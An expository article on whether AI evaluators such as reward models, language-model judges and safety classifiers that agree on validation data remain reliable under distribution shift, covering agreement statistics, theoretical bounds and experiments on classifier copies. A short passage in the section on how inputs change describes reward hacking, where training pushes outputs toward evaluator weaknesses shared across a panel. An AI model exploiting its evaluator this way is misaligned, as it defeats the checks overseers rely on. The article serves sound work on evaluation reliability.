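# Whether AI evaluators that agree on familiar tests also agree under distribution shift

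## Evaluators, agreement and unfamiliar inputs

An AI evaluator is a model that scores or classifies the outputs of another AI system. Developers use evaluators because human raters are slow and expensive, while a benchmark may produce thousands of responses and a training run may need a score for every answer. To check an evaluator, a developer compares it with human labels on a validation set or, where labels are scarce, with a second evaluator. When two evaluators agree, people tend to trust both on new inputs too. This confuses whether the evaluators will still agree when the inputs change with whether they will be right when they agree.

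Most evaluators are reward models, language-model judges or safety classifiers. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual construction: a language model with an extra linear layer that outputs the score. People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training pushes the chosen response's score above the other's. Under the standard assumption (the Bradley–Terry model), the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A scores 2 points higher. In *RRC* (2026), researchers trained reward models on 40,500 labelled preferences and used the scores to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama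 model on open-ended tasks, where no fixed rule can check an answer.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions for scoring. The translation benchmark *M-GATE* (2026) has a model translate an English text into another language and back. Three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then score how much of the meaning survived on a scale from 1 to 5.

A safety classifier labels whether a response violates a written policy. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sends 12,000 prompts to the system under test and has a group of evaluators label each response. The percentage of violations sets the system's grade, from Poor to Excellent.

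Both benchmarks use a panel, which is a group of evaluators that score the same items and whose verdicts are combined by a vote, a mean or some other rule. They do so mainly to reduce the effect of favouritism. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a comparison of eight models on medical questions, every judge favoured its own model's answers, ranking them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) collects evidence that the preference extends to models of the same family, and even to unrelated models that behave similarly. Averaging over evaluators from three vendors dilutes a bias specific to one vendor, but not a bias that all three share.

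*Dashboard2Code* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild interactive dashboards, tested its evaluation by adding GPT-5.1 as a second judge. The scores were nearly identical on two of three measures and fluctuated slightly on the third, and the ranking of models stayed the same. The paper concludes that these results "strongly validate the robustness and reliability" of the evaluation. They do show that the choice between these judges hardly mattered on these items, but they don't establish reliability, because two judges with the same blind spot could have produced the same results.

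### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two evaluators give the same verdict. It is easy to compute and easy to overread, because two evaluators that pass nearly everything will agree on nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each evaluator passes an item. A kappa of 1 means the verdicts are identical, and 0 means the evaluators agree only as often as expected by chance.

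Suppose two judges each pass 90% of items and agree on 85% of them. By chance, both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. On 200 items, the judges would both pass 165, both fail 5, and disagree on 30. Each judge fails 20 items, but the other judge also fails only 5 of those. If the judges are meant to catch bad outputs, the 85% figure is misleading, because they mostly fail different items.

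*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa concretely. When two evaluators pass items at the same rate, kappa is the share of verdicts one would have to copy from the other to produce their level of agreement, if it chose the rest at random with that same pass rate. The two judges above agree about as much as if one had copied a sixth of its verdicts from the other and chosen the rest at random.

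Kappa depends on the pass rate. If the two judges had each passed 50% of items, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for kappa was still about 0.2 wide at 400 items, so a modest difference between two kappas on a small validation set may be due to chance. Despite these problems, kappa is a better measure than raw agreement alone. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that raw agreement was well above kappa for all 21 judges they compared with human labels.

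The common measure for numerical scores is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two evaluators place the items and ignores the scores themselves. With $n$ items, no ties, and $d$ the difference between an item's two ranks, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports scores that a GPT judge and a Gemini judge gave to four systems on two metrics. The judges ranked the systems identically on one metric, a correlation of 1.0, but swapped the top two on the other, which lowers the correlation to 0.8. On that second metric, the Gemini judge gave one system 0.58 and the GPT judge gave it 0.48. Rank correlation can be perfect even when one judge is far more lenient, which matters a lot if a fixed score decides what passes. These rankings are also based on averages, so two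 judges can order four systems identically while disagreeing about many of the individual answers.

None of these measures refers to the correct answer. Accuracy does, but it only limits how often two evaluators can agree, as *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) showed for image classifiers and human observers. Suppose two evaluators give pass/fail verdicts and each is right on 70% of items. If they err on the same 30%, they agree on every item. If their errors never coincide, exactly one of them is wrong on 60% of items, so they agree on 40%. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of items and both are wrong on 9%, so they agree on 58%. Agreement can fall anywhere between 40% and 100%, so equal benchmark scores are weak evidence that two evaluators make the same mistakes.

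Geirhos and colleagues therefore apply kappa to whether each answer is right or wrong, instead of to the verdicts, and call the result error consistency. Calculating it requires labels, and interpreting it requires care when the evaluators' accuracies differ. A derivation in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) implies that two evaluators whose accuracies differ by 20 percentage points cannot have an error consistency above about 0.62, however similar their mistakes are.

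### How the inputs change

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines distribution shift as any difference between training and test data in the joint distribution of inputs and correct labels. This definition is broad, so for evaluators it helps to separate four cases.

The most familiar kind of distribution shift is a change of topic. Lin and colleagues trained reward models on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The same labellers annotated both sets of summaries, so the shift came from the material rather than the raters' taste.

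The prompts can also stay the same while a new model writes the responses. This happens whenever a developer uses an old evaluator on a new system, and it is easy to overlook because the test set looks unchanged. Lin and colleagues produced such a shift by having Llama-3-8B answer prompts from a set they had used to validate their reward models.

Optimising against an evaluator is a worse form of distribution shift than a change of topic, because it pushes outputs towards the evaluator's weaknesses, which new topics hit only by accident. When a reward model supplies the training signal, training favours outputs that score highly, including some that do so because the reward model is wrong about them. The learned reward then diverges from the true one, an effect known as over-optimisation or reward hacking. If the members of a panel share weaknesses, an output that exploits one member may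 well score highly with the others too.

The last case is a change in the mix of inputs, which Yu and colleagues call subpopulation shift. It can lower agreement even when the judges stay the same and see no new kinds of items. Suppose two judges agree on 95% of easy items and 60% of hard ones. They will agree on 91.5% of a validation set in which 90% of the items are easy, but on only 77.5% of a set split evenly between easy and hard items.

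In another comparison, Lin and colleagues tested ordinary reward models against the implicit ones produced by direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The ordinary models were more accurate in 52% of experiments on held-out data from the training distribution, and in more than 90% on data from other sources. The comparison measured accuracy, not agreement, but it shows that a validation set can fail to separate two evaluators that differ consistently on unfamiliar data. The underlying condition is called underspecification, in which many models fit the training data and score similarly in validation but behave differently on other inputs.

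### What an observer without labels can see

When a panel gives pass/fail verdicts on a new item, its members can all be right, all be wrong, or split with the majority either right or wrong. How often each outcome occurs depends on how much the members' errors overlap. The table shows the arithmetic for two hypothetical panels of three evaluators, where each evaluator is 80% accurate.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Identical errors |
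|---|---|---|
| Agree, right | 51.2% | 80% |
| Agree, wrong | 0.8% | 20% |
| Split, majority right | 38.4% | 0% |
| Split, majority wrong | 9.6% | 0% |

The second panel's judges never disagree, so its effective number of judges is one. Its unanimous verdicts are wrong 20% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for the first panel, which is unanimous on barely half the items. An observer without labels can see only whether a verdict is unanimous or split, so the second panel looks more reliable to them.

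If an item has one correct verdict and two evaluators disagree on it, at least one of them is wrong. Two evaluators that agree on 85% of items must therefore have an average error rate of at least 7.5%. Agreement doesn't set a similar upper limit, since both could be wrong on every item where they agree. Estimating accuracy from agreement requires an assumption about how their errors are related. People do make such assumptions, and Yu and colleagues list model agreement among the methods for predicting performance on unlabelled data.

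Some ways of combining verdicts hide disagreement between evaluators. For example, scores of 5, 5 and 2 have the same mean as scores of 4, 4 and 4. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* takes the lower of its two judges' scores, so that neither judge can inflate a result alone. MLCommons chose its combination rule mainly to reduce the number of violations that the panel labels as safe, and accepts many false alarms as a result. Both are sensible precautions against a single lenient evaluator, but neither helps when every evaluator is lenient on the same item.

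When the panel disagrees on an item, a person can review it. People also need to check some unanimous verdicts, because otherwise they will never see the items on which the panel agreed and was wrong. Where no labels exist, the next best option is to choose judges that have less reason to share a bias. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of a dental-hygiene chatbot, compares judges related to the chatbot's underlying model or to the source of its training data with one that is related to neither. This comparison can reveal whether related judges favour the chatbot, but not a mistake that all the model families make.

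### The meanings of calibration

Calibrating evaluators with labelled data can fix part of this problem. However, "calibration" has several meanings, and an evaluator can be calibrated in one sense but not another.

An evaluator is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of verdicts with similar confidence. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) extends this measure to reward models by treating the choice between two responses as a classification, and applies it under shifts in both prompts and responses.

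*InfAlign* (2024) defines calibration differently. It calls a reward model calibrated if a response's score equals its rank among a reference model's responses to the same prompt, so that a score of 0.8 means the response beats 80% of them. The researchers used a helpfulness reward model to score 100 responses to each of ten prompts, and on most prompts the scores differed substantially from the ranks.

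In the broader statistical sense, calibration means using labelled data to adjust a model or estimate its error rates. MLCommons adjusted evaluators by fine-tuning them on responses that three human raters had labelled. It also gave them an adjustable threshold that trades missed violations against false alarms. A calibrated subset of a panel is a few members, chosen or adjusted based on how well they fit labelled data, that are used in place of the whole panel.

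Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate error rates instead and leave the judge alone. Their method needs the judge's sensitivity $q_1$ (the share of correct answers that it passes) and specificity $q_0$ (the share of incorrect answers that it fails). If the judge passes a share $p$ of all answers, the corrected estimate of the share that is really correct is

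$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 will pass 60% of answers when half are correct, and the formula corrects this to 50%. With those error rates, a pass rate of 30% and a very large test set, about 200 human-labelled examples are enough to narrow the 95% confidence interval to less than 0.1.

The corrected estimate stays unbiased when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled set and the new data, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. The other correction methods that Lee and colleagues examined become biased under this shift. But a new topic, a new model or optimisation against the judge may change the judge's sensitivity and specificity. A harder mix of items can change them too, because a judge that catches nine in ten blatantly bad answers may catch far fewer subtly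 bad ones.

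## What theory says agreement on one set of inputs implies for another

Suppose two evaluators agree on nearly all of a validation set. If new inputs are of the same kinds and only the proportions differ, there is a simple upper limit on how often the evaluators could disagree on them.

Let $S(x)$ be the share of familiar inputs that belong to kind $x$, $T(x)$ the share of new inputs that do, and $d(x)$ the share of inputs of that kind on which the evaluators disagree. Their total disagreement is $D_S = \sum S(x)\,d(x)$ on the familiar inputs and $D_T = \sum T(x)\,d(x)$ on the new ones. Multiplying and dividing each term of the second sum by $S(x)$ gives

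$$D_T = \sum_x \frac{T(x)}{S(x)}\, S(x)\, d(x) \;\le\; W \, D_S, \qquad W = \max_x \frac{T(x)}{S(x)}$$

The fraction $T(x)/S(x)$ is the density ratio, the factor by which a kind of input has become more common. $W$ is its largest value.

For example, suppose one kind of input makes up 4% of the familiar set, and the evaluators differ on half of it and nowhere else, so they disagree on 2% of the familiar set. If that kind makes up 60% of the new set and they still differ on half of it, they disagree on 30% of the new set. The density ratio is 60/4 = 15, and 15 × 2% = 30%, so the bound is exact here. If the 2% had instead come from the other kinds, whose share fell from 96% to 40%, disagreement would have dropped to about 0.8%. So 98% agreement on the familiar set could mean 70% or about 99% agreement on the new set, depending on which inputs the evaluators disagreed about. A developer who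 records disagreement separately for each kind can calculate the new rate instead of bounding it.

The bound quickly becomes useless as $W$ grows. At $W = 15$, it exceeds 100% once familiar disagreement passes 6.7%, and even a kind of input that is still rare after the shift can make $W$ enormous. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) replaces the largest ratio with an average. One version of the argument gives $D_T \le \sqrt{A \, D_S}$, where $A$ is the average squared density ratio over the familiar inputs. The paper's proof is for errors that evaluators share, but the same steps work for disagreement. Suppose a kind of input grows from 0.01% to 1% of the set while the rest barely changes. $W$ is then 100, so with a familiar disagreement of 2%, the original bound is a meaningless 200%, while the averaged bound is about 20%.

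Both versions assume that $d(x)$ stays the same, and whether it does depends on how finely the developer divides the inputs into kinds. If "coding questions" is one kind and the new coding questions are harder, the evaluators may disagree on them more often, and the bound can fail. Narrower kinds make the assumption safer, but more of those kinds will have no familiar examples. If every text is its own kind, almost every new response belongs to a kind without any.

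The bound gives no information about such inputs, because $S(x)$ is zero, which makes the density ratio infinite, and the evaluators' record contains nothing about $d(x)$. If a share $u$ of the new inputs belongs to kinds absent from the familiar set, the strongest provable bound is $D_T \le W D_S + u$, with $W$ taken over the kinds that did occur. When $u$ is 100%, two evaluators that agreed on every familiar input could disagree on every new one. Germain and colleagues include a term like $u$ in their error bound and assume that it is small. Others avoid the problem by assumption; *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work requires a density ratio that is either bounded or known exactly. Both kinds of assumption are hard to justify for a reward model used in training, because optimisation can produce outputs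 that were practically absent from the validation set.

### Underspecification

Two evaluators can learn very different things and still rarely disagree in validation. Suppose one reward model has learned to prefer long answers and another to prefer answers that cite sources. In the validation data, long answers nearly always cite sources, and only 2% of answers have one feature without the other. If the features are unrelated in the new data and each occurs in half the answers, then half the answers will have exactly one feature, 25 times the share in validation, and the evaluators will disagree half the time.

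D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many predictors with similar expected error on the training distribution. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions. Validation on held-out data from the training distribution can't show which predictor to prefer, so the one the developer gets depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed. Even if one predictor has learned exactly what the developer wanted, the pipeline may return another.

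In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. D'Amour and colleagues later connected this to how models behave when deployed on other inputs.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" distinguishes underspecification from structural failure, in which using the wrong rule improves accuracy on the training data. Its example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they suspected were cancerous. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so the most accurate model on that data would use them, but the rule would be useless on unmarked lesions.

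Two networks trained on the inked photographs would probably both learn to use the ink, and they could go on agreeing on unmarked lesions while both missed cancers. When the problem is underspecification, models tend to fail in different ways, so new disagreement within a panel is a useful warning sign of it. But continued agreement doesn't rule out a structural failure that all the evaluators share.

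### From disagreement to error

Because every disagreement involves at least one error, two evaluators' disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. For pass/fail verdicts there is an exact relation. Each disagreement contains one error and each shared mistake contains two, so

$$\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} = \frac{D}{2} + J$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the error rates, $D$ is the disagreement and $J$ is the joint error, the share of items on which both are wrong. Germain and colleagues state the same identity for a whole panel, averaged over pairs of its members. On a scale with more than two verdicts, two evaluators can both be wrong and still differ, so the equality no longer holds, but the limit on disagreement does.

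Only the disagreement rate, $D$, can be measured without labels. Suppose two judges each err on 10% of familiar items, disagree on 12% and are both wrong on 4%. On new items they still disagree on 12%, but are now both wrong on 24%. If they still err equally often, each judge's error rate has tripled to 30%, while their agreement rate is unchanged. One of the bounds from Germain and colleagues includes a term for the change in joint error between the two sets. They explain that it cannot be estimated without labels from the new set, and that in practice they assume it is low and neglect it. People make the same assumption when they trust two judges on new items because the judges still agree.

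With further assumptions, the familiar labels can limit the joint error too. Germain and colleagues apply the density-ratio argument to $J$ instead of $D$. When no new input belongs to an unseen kind, this gives

$$\text{average error on new inputs} \;\le\; \frac{D_T}{2} + W J_S$$

where $J_S$ is the joint error on the familiar inputs. Using the density ratio of the inputs alone requires covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the correct verdicts for a given input do not. It also requires the rate of shared mistakes within each kind to stay the same. In the earlier example, the evaluators disagree on 30% of the new set and $W$ is 15. If they were both wrong on 1% of the familiar set, their average error on the new set is at least 15% and at most 15% + 15 × 1% = 30%. This is a real guarantee, but it relies on a measured disagreement, a known density ratio and some labels,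 and the agreement rate in validation appears nowhere in it.

For numerical scores, the corresponding result is the ambiguity decomposition that Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published in 1995. Let $f_1, \dots, f_k$ be the scores of a panel, $\bar f$ their mean and $y$ the correct score. Then

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (f_i - y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2$$

The panel's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their ambiguity, which is the average squared distance of their scores from the panel's mean. For example, if three members give scores of 5, 5 and 2 and the correct score is 3, their squared errors are 4, 4 and 1, which average 3. Their mean score is 4, so the ambiguity is 2 and the panel's squared error is 1.

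The squared error of the mean is therefore never larger than the members' average squared error, and disagreement lowers it when the members' own errors are held fixed. But the decomposition can't be used to estimate the panel's error without labels. If the correct score had been 1, the ambiguity would still have been 2, but the panel's squared error would have been 9. A panel that scores the item 4, 4 and 4 has no ambiguity, yet its mean has the same error as the divided panel's in both cases.

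### Bounds that search for disagreement

The results so far concern evaluators that a developer already has. Learning theorists have also asked how much *any* two classifiers of a given type could disagree, and used the answer to bound the error of one of them on new data. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved the best-known bound of this type in 2010. In the form given by Germain and colleagues, the error of a classifier $h$ satisfies

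$$e_T(h) \;\le\; e_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda$$

Here $e_S$ and $e_T$ are error rates on familiar and new inputs, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the class of classifiers being considered. The middle term is the largest change, between familiar and new inputs, in how often any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree. The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the two error rates for $h^*$, the classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ that makes this sum smallest.

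On new inputs, the error of $h$ is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the disagreement between them. That disagreement exceeds their disagreement on familiar inputs by at most the middle term. Their disagreement on familiar inputs is at most the sum of their errors there. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

The middle term also limits how much the disagreement between any two classifiers can change from familiar inputs to new ones, according to a lemma in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020). If the term were 10 percentage points, two classifiers that disagreed on 2% of familiar inputs could disagree on at most 12% of new ones.

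The bound is useful only if $\lambda$ is small, meaning that some classifier in the class does well on both sets. This can fail if the two sets need different rules, and checking it requires labels from both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if even the best shared classifier does poorly, making the two sets of inputs look alike cannot reduce the error.

The other difficulty is that the middle term covers every pair in the class. A flexible class usually contains some pair that agrees on one set and disagrees on the other, which pushes the term towards 100%. Estimating the term from samples adds a penalty that grows with the flexibility of the class. For linear classifiers with 99 features and 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each set, Redko and colleagues' formula gives a penalty of about 1.8 at 95% confidence. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous even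 for a class far simpler than any language model. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) instead uses an empirical regularity that links agreement to accuracy for many neural networks but fails on some shifts.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, get a tighter bound by considering only the classifier in use. They define its disagreement discrepancy with another classifier as the rate at which the two disagree on new inputs minus the rate on familiar ones. If the other classifier were always right, the discrepancy would equal the increase in the first classifier's error. No such classifier is available, so they train a "critic" to agree with the classifier in use on familiar inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. They then assume that the real increase in error is no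 larger than the discrepancy the critic achieves.

With $n_S$ familiar and $n_T$ new inputs held out for testing, the bound holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

$$e_T \;\le\; \hat e_S + \hat\Delta + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4 n_T)\,\ln(1/\delta)}{2\, n_S\, n_T}}$$

where $\hat e_S$ is the measured error on familiar inputs and $\hat\Delta$ is the critic's measured discrepancy. Suppose a classifier errs on 8% of familiar inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of familiar inputs and 25% of new ones. With 5,000 inputs of each sort and $\delta$ = 1%, the bound is 8% + 22% + 4.8%, or about 35%.

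Rosenfeld and Garg tested this on 11 image datasets. With critics that used only the classifier's output scores, the bound held in 98.9% of cases, excluding classifiers trained to make familiar and new inputs look alike. Four earlier methods for estimating error without labels avoided underestimating the error in only 12% to 30% of the same cases. But the bound was less precise, differing from the true error by 15 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the best earlier method.

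If a determined search finds no simple classifier that fits the familiar data and disagrees on the new data, that is much better evidence than agreement between two judges, because a second judge isn't looking for ways to disagree. But the method still depends on the assumption about the critic, which Rosenfeld and Garg show is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. They write that bounding error under distribution shift is "fundamentally impossible without assumptions".

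Their main argument for the assumption is that nobody chooses the new inputs or the correct labels to make the classifier fail. This is plausible for photographs from a different camera, but much less so for outputs optimised against a reward model. The experiments already show a milder failure, in which the bound held in only 75% of cases when training had made familiar and new inputs look alike, because this training also suppresses the disagreement that a critic needs. A developer who drops every judge that disagrees with the rest weakens a panel's agreement as evidence in much the same way.

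### Majority votes and correlated errors

The usual argument for a panel is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If every judge is right more than half the time and the judges err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows, approaching 100%. If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 34.3% and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such judges, it is right about 90% of the time.

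Both conditions can fail on new inputs. If a shift leaves each judge right 40% of the time, adding judges makes the majority verdict less accurate. A majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and a majority of nine about 27%.

Independence can also fail because some items are harder than others. Suppose half the items are easy, with each judge right on 95% of them, and half are hard, with each judge right on 45%, and the judges err independently within each half. Their overall accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of three is right only about 71% of the time, because it gains a little on the easy items and loses a little on the hard ones. Across the whole set, the judges' errors correlate at about 0.30, even though no judge influences another and they share no bias. If the new set contains only hard items, the majority's accuracy falls to 42.5%, below a single judge's 45%.

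The Kish formula, named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish, converts correlation into an effective number of judges. Code each verdict as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let every judge's errors have variance $v$. The average of $k$ independent errors has variance $v/k$. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of $\phi$, the variance is instead $v(1 + (k-1)\phi)/k$. Setting this equal to $v/n_{\text{eff}}$ gives

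$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\phi}$$

When the correlations differ between pairs of judges, researchers usually replace $\phi$ with the mean correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a mean of roughly 0.39 for a nine-judge panel. At 0.39, three judges are equivalent to 3/1.78, or about 1.7, independent judges, and nine are equivalent to 9/4.12, or about 2.2. Adding more judges at the same mean correlation cannot raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

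The formula is exact for the variance of an average when the correlations are equal, but it doesn't determine how often a majority is right. The table shows two hypothetical panels of three judges. In both, each judge is right 70% of the time and each pair has an error correlation of 0.39, so both have an effective number of about 1.7.

| Judges that are right | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 44.4% | 57.2% |
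| Two | 38.4% | 0% |
| One | 0% | 38.4% |
| None | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| **Majority right** | **82.8%** | **57.2%** |

In panel A, a judge errs either alone or together with both others, so the majority corrects every error that isn't unanimous. Its accuracy is higher than the 78.4% for a majority of independent judges. In panel B, two judges often err together and outvote the one that is right, so the majority does worse than any single judge. A majority's error rate is at most twice the judges' average error rate, because the majority is wrong only when more than half the judges are.

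An observer without labels would find it hard to tell these panels apart, because both are unanimous on 61.6% of items and any two judges disagree equally often in both. But panel A's unanimous verdicts are wrong 28% of the time, compared with 7% for panel B, even though panel A's majority vote is more accurate overall.

### What has to be measured

Theory establishes how far disagreement can grow when known kinds of input become more or less common. It also establishes that agreement alone can never put an upper limit on error. Once new inputs exist, a developer can easily check whether two evaluators agree on them by running both and counting the disagreements. Before then, the developer can look for inputs on which the two would disagree. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which include measuring performance separately for each kind of input and changing one feature of an input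 to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. For instance, lengthening an answer without improving it would make the reward model that learned to prefer length disagree with the one that learned to prefer citations.

Determining whether the evaluators are right on the new set requires labels from that set, but the identity for pass/fail verdicts shows which items to label. When two evaluators disagree, exactly one is wrong, so labelling disagreements does not improve an estimate of their average error rate. Labelling items where they agree provides the missing quantity, the rate at which both are wrong.

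In the running example, the evaluators disagree on 30% of the new set. Suppose people label a random 200 of the items on which they agree, and both evaluators are wrong on 20 of them. The joint error is then about 10% of 70%, or 7%. Adding half the disagreement rate gives an average error rate of 15% + 7% = 22%, with a margin of about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. The estimate requires no density ratio and no assumption about how the evaluators' errors are related, and it works equally well for kinds of input that never occurred in validation.

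## Experiments on classifiers: agreement before and after a shift

An evaluator that returns a verdict, such as pass or fail, is a classifier. Researchers have measured agreement across hundreds of models and many distribution shifts only for classifiers. Most of these experiments used photographs or pairs of sentences, so their exact numbers won't carry over to reward models or language-model judges. But the researchers had correct labels for the new inputs, so they could check whether the classifiers still agreed and whether they were right.

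### Classifiers that differ only in their random seed

The simplest experiment is to train one classifier many times on the same data, changing only the random choices made in training. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) did this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They fine-tuned 100 copies to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the last layer, which outputs the classification.

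On 9,815 familiar examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same verdict 93.1% of the time on average. All 100 copies got the same 526 examples wrong. If their errors had been independent, the copies would almost certainly never have all missed the same example. Some of the 526 have questionable labels, but others require counting or world knowledge, which suggests that all the copies shared some weaknesses.

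McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The copies' accuracy on swapped pairs like this one ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. HANS has only two verdicts (implied or not implied), so the worst copy must have labeled every pair as implied and disagreed with the best copy on 66% of them. Two copies typically disagreed on only 7% of familiar examples.

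The copies mostly gave the same answers on passive sentences, and those answers were mostly wrong. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers", but no copy scored above 4% on such pairs. Only two verdicts were possible, so whenever two copies disagreed, one of them was right. Any two copies must therefore have agreed on at least 92% of the passive pairs. A developer who looked for new disagreement would have noticed the problem with swapped sentences but missed the one with passives.

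Later work found that the 100 copies fall into two groups. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), one group uses syntax and does relatively well when word overlap is misleading, while the other treats a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. The groups also occupy separate regions of weight space, each with low training loss. A panel drawn entirely from the bag-of-words group would probably give the same wrong answer on many of the misleading pairs.

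Choosing the copy with the best validation score is unlikely to help. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes fine-tuning the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The 15% of copies with the highest validation scores beat the average on a separate test set by only 0.09 percentage points. The validation differences were therefore mostly noise, even though both sets contained familiar inputs. Validation scores were more informative for the larger version of BERT, whose copies differed more in real quality.

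D'Amour and colleagues ran similar experiments in several fields to support their claim that underspecification is common. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Heavily pixelating the photographs lowered the average to 19.7% and raised the standard deviation to 2.4 points. Changing the brightness lowered the average only to 60.7% and raised the standard deviation to 0.3 points.

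They also measured agreement on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions. Besides ResNet-50, they tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on far more images.

| Classifier and test set | Average accuracy | Average agreement between two copies | Same wrong answer (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.9% | 84.0% | 8.1% |
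| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 25.9% | 49.1% | 23.2% |
| BiT, ImageNet | 86.2% | 93.6% | 7.4% |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 52.0% | 74.7% | 22.7% |

The last column is agreement minus accuracy. Two copies can't both be right more often than their average accuracy, so any agreement beyond that must consist of identical wrong answers.

The sharp fall in agreement on ObjectNet was a useful warning. Part of the fall came from the choice of objects, since two copies of ResNet-50 agreed on only 75.5% of the ImageNet photographs that show ObjectNet's classes. But accuracy fell further than agreement, so the copies' shared verdicts became less reliable. When two copies agreed on an ObjectNet photograph, they were wrong at least 47% of the time. The accuracy and agreement figures for ImageNet imply that they were wrong at most 19% of the time there.

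In their language experiments, D'Amour and colleagues also varied the pretraining. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times on the same sentence task that McCoy and colleagues used. Accuracy on familiar examples stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, and its rank correlation with accuracy on HANS was only 0.07. Familiar accuracy was more strongly correlated with accuracy on some other shifted tests, at about 0.4 for misspelled sentences and 0.47 for the image model BiT on ObjectNet.

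Another of their tasks resembles reward modeling because the model returns a score. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, and the copies' ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then had each copy rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. They correlated the difference between the two ratings with the share of women in each profession. This correlation was about 0.3 in some copies and 0.7 in others, so copies with nearly the same validation score relied on gender to very different degrees.

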